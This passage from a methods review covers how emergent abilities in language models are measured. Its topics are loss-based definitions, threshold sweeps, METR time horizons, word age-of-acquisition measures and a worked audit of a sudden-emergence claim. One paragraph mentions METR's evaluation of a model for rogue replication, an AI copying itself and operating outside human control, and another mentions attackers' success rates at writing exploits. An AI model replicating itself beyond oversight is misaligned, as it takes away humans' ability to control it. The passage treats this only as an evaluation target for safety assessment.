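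Scores from all three model sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on separate curves for most tasks when plotted against training compute. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, school mathematics problems and the Chinese counterparts of both, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition covers both learning curves and scaling curves, since either more training or a larger model can lower the loss. The turning point at a loss of 2.2 marks where the ability begins, but it doesn't show that the ability arrives suddenly, and the paper describes a gradual climb after that point.

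Even when performance is plotted against loss, a relative threshold can place emergence at different points for models that follow the same curve. Suppose two models both score 5% at a loss of 2.1, 10% at 2.0, 20% at 1.9 and 40% at 1.7, but the small model finishes training at a loss of 2.0 and the large one at 1.7. If the threshold is half of each model's maximum score, it is 5% for the small model and 20% for the large one, so the same ability appears to emerge at a loss of 2.1 in the small model and 1.9 in the large one.

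To check whether the turning point came from using accuracy as the metric, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already improving before then, but a model can improve it without knowing any answers. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The team therefore counts only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models reached that level at about the same loss at which accuracy began to rise.

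They apply this argument to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, and the smaller models' smooth improvement came mostly from spreading their guesses more evenly. The arithmetic is sound given that assumption. Scores on a continuous metric should be compared with chance, just as accuracy is.

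The team also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens. These fell on largely the same curves as the checkpoints, which suggests that unfinished training wasn't distorting the results. However, none scored clearly better than guessing on the four tests with a turning point, so the evidence from beyond that point comes from the checkpoints of three training runs.

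*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained models of four sizes to continue several interleaved number sequences, each marked by a symbol. When a symbol reappeared, the model had to resume the matching sequence. Larger models learned this after fewer examples, but in one version of the test all four sizes learned it at a loss of about 0.065 (on that task's own scale). In another version, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

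### Where equal loss does not mean equal ability

The agreement between sizes depends on using the same training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between loss on training text and loss on other tests depended largely on the training data, and that even drastic changes in model design had little effect on it. Two models with the same loss on the same data should therefore do about equally well on other tests, but the comparison is unreliable if their training data differ.

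In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues gave Llama 2, an English-centred model with 7 billion parameters, further training in other languages. One version was trained only on the new language, while the other's training data also included 20% English. The two ended up predicting text in the new language almost equally well, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without English never made a similar gain. The version without English had largely lost the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

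Berti and colleagues consider this a direct contradiction of Du and colleagues' thesis. It contradicts the broad claim that loss alone predicts ability, but not the narrower claim, which Du and colleagues limited to models trained on a fixed body of text. The two model versions compared here were trained on different mixtures.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) is harder to reconcile even with the narrower claim. It compares models of the same family, size and amount of training data that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks. But some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models had a lower loss but worse results than others in the same group. The paper studies how well models adapt to further training, whereas Du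 and colleagues tested models by prompting alone, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

Raw losses also can't be compared between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the loss per token is 2.0 for the first model and 2.5 for the second. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. That would put the losses in the same units, but it would not remove the effect of different training data. Loss is therefore not a safe common axis for the nine models in Liu and colleagues' study, which come from several families.

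### Gaps between model sizes

Another weakness of a crossing on a scaling curve is that few models lie near it. In the three-digit addition results that Berti and colleagues quote, accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The score passed 50% somewhere between those sizes, but the larger is more than 13 times the smaller. A straight line between the two scores puts the crossing at about 59 billion parameters on a logarithmic axis and 108 billion on a linear one, and there isn't enough data to tell which estimate is closer.

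Thresholds of 10%, 50% and 75% all fall in this gap, so a rule that picks the first model to pass would give 175 billion parameters for each. The scores fit either a jump at 20 billion parameters or a steady rise over the whole range. Changing the threshold can't show how sudden the rise was if every threshold falls between the same two models' scores.

Three more models, with about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters, would locate each threshold crossing to within a factor of two in model size. If they were trained on the same number of tokens as the 175-billion-parameter model, they would together need about 94% as much compute as it did. Training the 48-billion model first, and then only the model on the side where the crossing lies, would take less compute. This works for one threshold at a time, and only if scores rise consistently with size.

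Pretraining loss can help here, because checkpoints from a few runs give many points on one curve. Du and colleagues' three long runs would provide almost 200 at their stated spacing. To convert a loss threshold η into a model size N, they use a standard scaling law for models trained on the same number of tokens:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would approach, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. (This α is not a threshold fraction.) The conversion magnifies small errors. If η is 0.5 above L∞ and α is 0.1, an error of 0.02 in η changes the estimated size by a factor of about 1.5. That is still much smaller than a 13-fold gap, provided that the scaling law holds and equal loss means equal ability.

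Another approach is to compare many existing models. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Performance didn't change sharply with model size on any of the 12 benchmarks. But the models came from many developers and were trained differently, so sudden jumps at different sizes in different families could average out to a smooth curve. A study like this describes the whole population of models well, but it can't rule out a jump in any one family.

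With only one training run per size, it is uncertain at what size models cross the threshold, even if the sizes are closely spaced. This is because success can depend on the random seed, as it did for the smallest models that Baherwani and colleagues tested. Suppose the chance of success is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third. With one run per size, the first success comes at the smallest size 20% of the time, at the middle size 40% and at the largest 36%. There is also a 10% chance that the smallest model succeeds and the middle one fails, so the curve rises and then falls. Zhao and colleagues attribute some of the up-and-down scaling curves in BIG-Bench to this kind of variation. With several runs per size, a researcher could estimate the size at which half of the runs succeed, which depends much less on any single seed.

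## Testing a claim over a range of thresholds and reporting it

A claim that one ability emerged before another, or that it emerged suddenly, may be true at a threshold of 50% and false at 90%. Researchers can easily check this by recomputing the crossing times at many thresholds from the scores they already have.

### The threshold sweep

This check, a threshold sweep, has five steps:

1. State the claim in terms of crossing times, such as "the model learns copying before addition".
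2. Choose a range of fractions, such as 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. The lowest threshold should be clearly above the chance level, and the highest should be low enough that noise on the plateau doesn't decide the result.
3. Find the crossing time at each fraction for every task, model and random seed, without changing the metric or the persistence rule.
4. Plot crossing time against fraction, with one line per task.
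5. Report the fractions at which the claim holds and those at which it fails.

The plot is a learning curve with its axes swapped. The flatter the line, the faster the score rose. If two lines cross, which task emerges first depends on the threshold fraction.

Varying the fraction tests only one of the researcher's choices, and others can matter more. In Liu and colleagues' study, the order of tasks was very similar across models under a fixed threshold of 80%, but much less similar under relative thresholds.

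### Two curves that change places

Curve A, the invented logistic curve used earlier, has its midpoint at 10 billion training tokens and a slope of 3 on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the same model's score on another task follows curve B, which has its midpoint at 20 billion tokens and a slope of 10. Both scores eventually approach 100%.

| Fraction of maximum | Curve A crosses at (billion tokens) | Curve B crosses at (billion tokens) | First |
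|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 12.1 | A |
| 25% | 4.3 | 15.5 | A |
| 50% | 10.0 | 20.0 | A |
| 75% | 23.2 | 25.8 | A |
| 80% | 29.0 | 27.5 | B |
| 90% | 54.0 | 33.2 | B |
| 95% | 95.8 | 39.4 | B |

To find where the order changes, let m be a curve's midpoint and k its slope. The curve reaches a fraction α of its maximum at

n = m × 10^(L/k), where L = ln(α/(1 − α))

Setting the two crossing times equal gives

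L = log₁₀(m_B/m_A) / (1/k_A − 1/k_B) = 0.301/0.233 ≈ 1.29

which corresponds to a fraction of about 78%. Both curves reach it at about 27 billion tokens.

These scores contain no noise, so testing the model on more questions would not remove the reversal. It happens because the curves cross at 27 billion tokens, with the model better at task A before that point and better at task B afterwards. If two curves have different maxima, a relative threshold divides each by its own maximum, and the order changes where the rescaled curves cross. They can cross even if one of the original scores is higher throughout training.

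Two logistic curves with the same slope never change order. With slopes of 3 and 4 and the midpoints above, the order would change only at a threshold of 97%, which is outside most sweeps. An accurate summary of curves A and B is that the model starts learning task A earlier but finishes learning task B earlier.

### When a reversal may be noise

In real data, noise can also make two lines cross. Repeating the sweep for each seed helps distinguish these crossings from those caused by the shapes of the curves, which should appear at a similar fraction in most runs, with a clear gap between the lines on either side.

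The same problem affects a well-known measure of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has a given chance of success. The formula for a success rate p is

time horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope of the fitted curve. Each model has its own h and β, so the ranking of models can depend on p.

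In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longer horizon, at 32 minutes compared with 27 for Opus 4.5. But the uncertainty is large (the 50% estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a range of 75 to 350 minutes), so the five-minute difference at 80% is weak evidence of a real reversal.

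METR (2026) later compared several ways of fitting the curves, and the one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. Some of the apparent differences in slope may therefore be noise. With a shared slope, the formula multiplies every h by the same number, so the ranking can't change with p.

The analysis also shows that failures at one end of a fitted curve can change where it crosses thresholds elsewhere. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the fitted curve became steeper. Researchers who sweep thresholds on a fitted curve should therefore also plot the raw scores.

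### Neural age of acquisition

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* includes a sweep of this kind. A word's neural age of acquisition is the base-10 logarithm of the training step at which its surprisal has fallen a set fraction of the way from its highest to its lowest value. The fraction sets a range threshold. The paper reports the measure at a fraction of 0.50 and as an average over ten fractions from 0.50 to 0.95.

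The experiment tested whether feedback helps a small GPT-2 model learn words. In the full method, the model practises by continuing a text, and a trained teacher model writes its own continuation as a demonstration. A reward model scores both continuations, and the GPT-2 model trains on the results. The study compared this method with ordinary training and with a version that used demonstrations but no practice, with five seeds each. The table converts some of the results to training steps.

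| Training method | Common words, BabyLM text: at 0.50 | Common words, BabyLM text: average | Children's words, BookCorpus text: at 0.50 | Children's words, BookCorpus text: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 870 | 1,510 | 1,000 | 1,820 |
| Demonstrations only | 400 | 1,410 | 460 | 930 |
| Practice and demonstrations | 130 | 890 | 290 | 1,290 |

On common words, the full method reached the halfway mark almost seven times as early as ordinary training. On the average measure it was only 1.7 times as early, and at a threshold fraction of 0.95 the two methods took about the same time. The method therefore greatly sped up early learning but did not help the model finish learning much sooner.

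On the children's words, the full method came first at 0.50, but training on demonstrations alone came first on average. Both differences are several times the standard errors, so variation between seeds probably doesn't explain them. However, the average for demonstrations alone is unusually close to its figure at 0.50 compared with the other three sets of results, so it is worth checking against the full curves.

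Averaging over fractions makes a result depend less on any one of them, but it can hide a change in which curve reaches the threshold first. Curves A and B have similar averages, about 24 and 26 billion tokens, but B takes twice as long as A to reach 50%, and A takes more than twice as long as B to reach 95%. For any curve that is logistic on a logarithmic axis, averaging over these ten fractions gives the same crossing time as a single threshold of about 76%. The average is little better than a single threshold for such curves, so researchers should publish the whole sweep alongside it.

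### Pairing speed with the final score

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* recommends also reporting final surprisal, because a model can learn a word quickly but not well. Chang and Bergen found that neither measure can replace the other. The lowest surprisal a model reached for a word correlated strongly with when it acquired the word (0.88 to 0.92), but mostly because models learned frequent words earlier and reached lower surprisal on them. After they adjusted for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

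Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) reused the measure in a study of verbs, *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*. They trained a model to predict the words describing an action from images from before and after it. They tested whether it helped to also train the model to predict one image from the other and the description.

When half of the training examples were of this second kind, in which the model works backwards from the later image, the model reached the halfway mark for verbs in about a third fewer steps. The gain was almost as large on the average measure, so the conclusion holds on either measure. A mixture with only one third language training gave a less consistent result. On verbs in unfamiliar combinations with objects, it was slightly faster than language training alone at 0.50 (2.63 against 2.66) but slower on average (3.15 against 3.11). Ma and colleagues fitted one curve to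 the pooled results of three seeds, so we can't tell from these figures whether such small differences would recur.

Reporting final surprisal as well as age of acquisition is most clearly useful for verbs that describe a manner of acting, such as "pet", where age of acquisition alone would not show the model's improvement. Backward prediction hardly changed these verbs' average age of acquisition (3.00 instead of 2.99) but lowered their final surprisal by 0.46 bits. The model therefore had to reach a lower surprisal to pass the same relative threshold, and did so in about the same time.

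### Conclusions that survive a sweep

Chang and Bergen repeated their analysis with cut-offs at every 10%. Nearly every significant effect kept the same direction, including the finding that models learn frequent words earlier. Their claim was about a trend across 611 words, so it could hold even if many pairs of words changed order. A claim about one pair of tasks is more likely to depend on the cut-off.

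An order can also be very stable across thresholds. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) simulated two kinds of learner and recorded which of two learning milestones came first, using 25 combinations of thresholds and 50 seeds for each learner. One learner always reached the milestones in the same order, and the other always in the opposite order. This is strong evidence for the two settings tested, although the paper varied thresholds in the definition of only one milestone. Billa's finding for hard tasks likewise held at every accuracy threshold tried.

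Ficarra and colleagues found that the choice of measure can matter more than the cut-off. They compared nine measures of how well a model knows a word. Some used sentences where the word belongs, some used sentences where it doesn't, and some compared the model's probabilities with those of a larger model. Different cut-offs for one measure mostly gave a similar order in which words were learned, but most pairs of measures gave orders that were weakly or even negatively correlated.

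For example, their model learned "the" before "climb" when measured by surprisal in sentences where the word belongs, but learned "climb" first when they compared its probabilities with the larger model's in sentences where the word doesn't belong. Depending on the measure, they could determine when the model learned anywhere from 197 to all 262 words. A researcher who varies the threshold but uses only one measure could therefore miss the larger source of disagreement.

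### Matching the rule to the question

The table suggests a rule for each of the questions that people most often ask about emergence.

| Question | Suggested rule | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the ability first show? | First score clearly above chance that lasts for several checkpoints, using partial credit or a continuous metric | Number of questions and the size of the noise |
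| When was it good enough to use? | Fixed threshold set by the use, with a metric that matches it | Why that level matters |
| How quickly did the model approach its own limit? | Range thresholds at 50% and 90% | Final score, and whether it had levelled off |
| In what order did abilities emerge? | The same fixed threshold for every model, or range thresholds within one model | Sweep, ties and tasks never learned |
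| Was the rise sudden? | Time from 10% to 90% of the range | Width in steps and as a multiple of training, plus the spacing of checkpoints |

For a dangerous ability, the success rate that matters depends on what someone could do with the ability. If attackers can easily try many times, a 10% success rate at writing working software exploits may already be serious, since at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time.

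A threshold set as a fraction of a model's maximum measures how far the model has progressed towards its own limit, but a safety decision depends on what the model can do now. If the decision depends on a success rate of 10%, for example, a model that levels off at 8% passes half of its maximum without ever reaching that rate, while a model that levels off at 60% reaches it well before half of its maximum.

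METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for specific dangers, including the automation of AI research and rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond earlier models. Choosing a threshold to suit a particular use can be difficult, because some uses need more reliability than current tests can measure. For example, METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

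### What to report

Readers need eight pieces of information to interpret or repeat a measurement of emergence:

- **Rule:** whether the threshold is fixed, relative or a range, and how many checkpoints in a row must pass.
- **Fraction:** the value used and the results of the sweep.
- **Denominator:** which maximum the threshold uses, and whether the limits come from the scores themselves or from a fitted curve. Chang and Bergen considered using the midpoint of each fitted curve, but for the word "for" this gave an age of acquisition of −9.6, or less than a billionth of a training step. The upper end of the fitted curve was at a surprisal of 156,753.5, although random guessing gives 14.9.
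- **Chance level:** the score from guessing, or from always giving the same answer if that is higher.
- **Metric:** how the test scores answers, their typical length and the number of questions.
- **Spacing:** the gaps between checkpoints or model sizes near the crossing. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* saved checkpoints every 10 steps between steps 100 and 500, but every 500 steps between 1,000 and 10,000, so later crossings are less certain.
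- **Seeds:** the number of runs and how much their crossing times differ.
- **Tasks never learned:** how many there were and how the analysis treated them. Ma and colleagues report that their average ages of acquisition for two groups of verbs cover 32 of 34 and 50 of 54, because the other curves could not be fitted.

### Auditing a claim of sudden emergence

Suppose a paper claims that "multi-step arithmetic emerges suddenly at 7B" (7 billion parameters). It tests four models of different sizes, each trained once on the same text. The test has 100 problems with four-digit answers, and only a completely correct answer gets credit. The paper places emergence at the first model to reach half of the best score. An auditor obtains the models' answers and also counts how many digits are right.

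| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 31% | 75% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 82% |

The auditor starts by repeating the paper's calculation. Half of the best score is 22%, and the 7-billion-parameter model is the first to reach it. That model is also the first to reach the threshold at every fraction from 5% to 70% of the best score, and the 14-billion-parameter model is the first from 75% upwards. The result looks stable only because there is no model between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the crossing could be anywhere in that gap.

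Next, the auditor checks the maximum score used to set the threshold. If someone later trains a 30-billion-parameter model that scores 80%, half of the maximum rises from 22% to 40%, and the model size at which the capability counts as emerging moves to 14 billion parameters. The paper should therefore give the required score of 22% as well as the fraction.

When the ability appears to begin depends on the metric. Guessing gets about 10% of digits right, but the smallest model gets 24%. Unless always giving the same digits would score as well, even this model has learned something about the task. Its score of zero on whole answers is weak evidence of inability, since a model with a true success rate of 3% would get none of 100 problems right about 5% of the time.

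The evidence for suddenness is weaker still. Whole-answer accuracy rises by about 13 points per doubling in model size, both between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and between 7 and 14 billion. The total gain is larger over the first interval (29 points, compared with 13) because it covers more than two doublings and the second covers only one. Digit accuracy rises by about 10, 16 and 7 points per doubling over the three intervals. These scores don't show a sharp jump, though there could still be one somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

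The auditor then asks about seeds and missing tasks. Each model size was run only once, so the 1.5-billion-parameter result might reflect an unlucky seed. The most useful extra experiments would be more runs at that size and a new model with about 3 billion parameters. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers tested 12 tasks, dropped three that no model learned, and chose arithmetic because its curve looked steepest, so arithmetic is a poor guide to how abilities usually emerge.

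The auditor's corrected version reads: "On 100 problems with four-digit answers, models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters got 0%, 2%, 31% and 44% completely right, with one training run per size. Accuracy passed 22%, half of the best score, somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest model already got 24% of digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Arithmetic had the steepest curve of the 12 tasks tested. No model learned three of the tasks."
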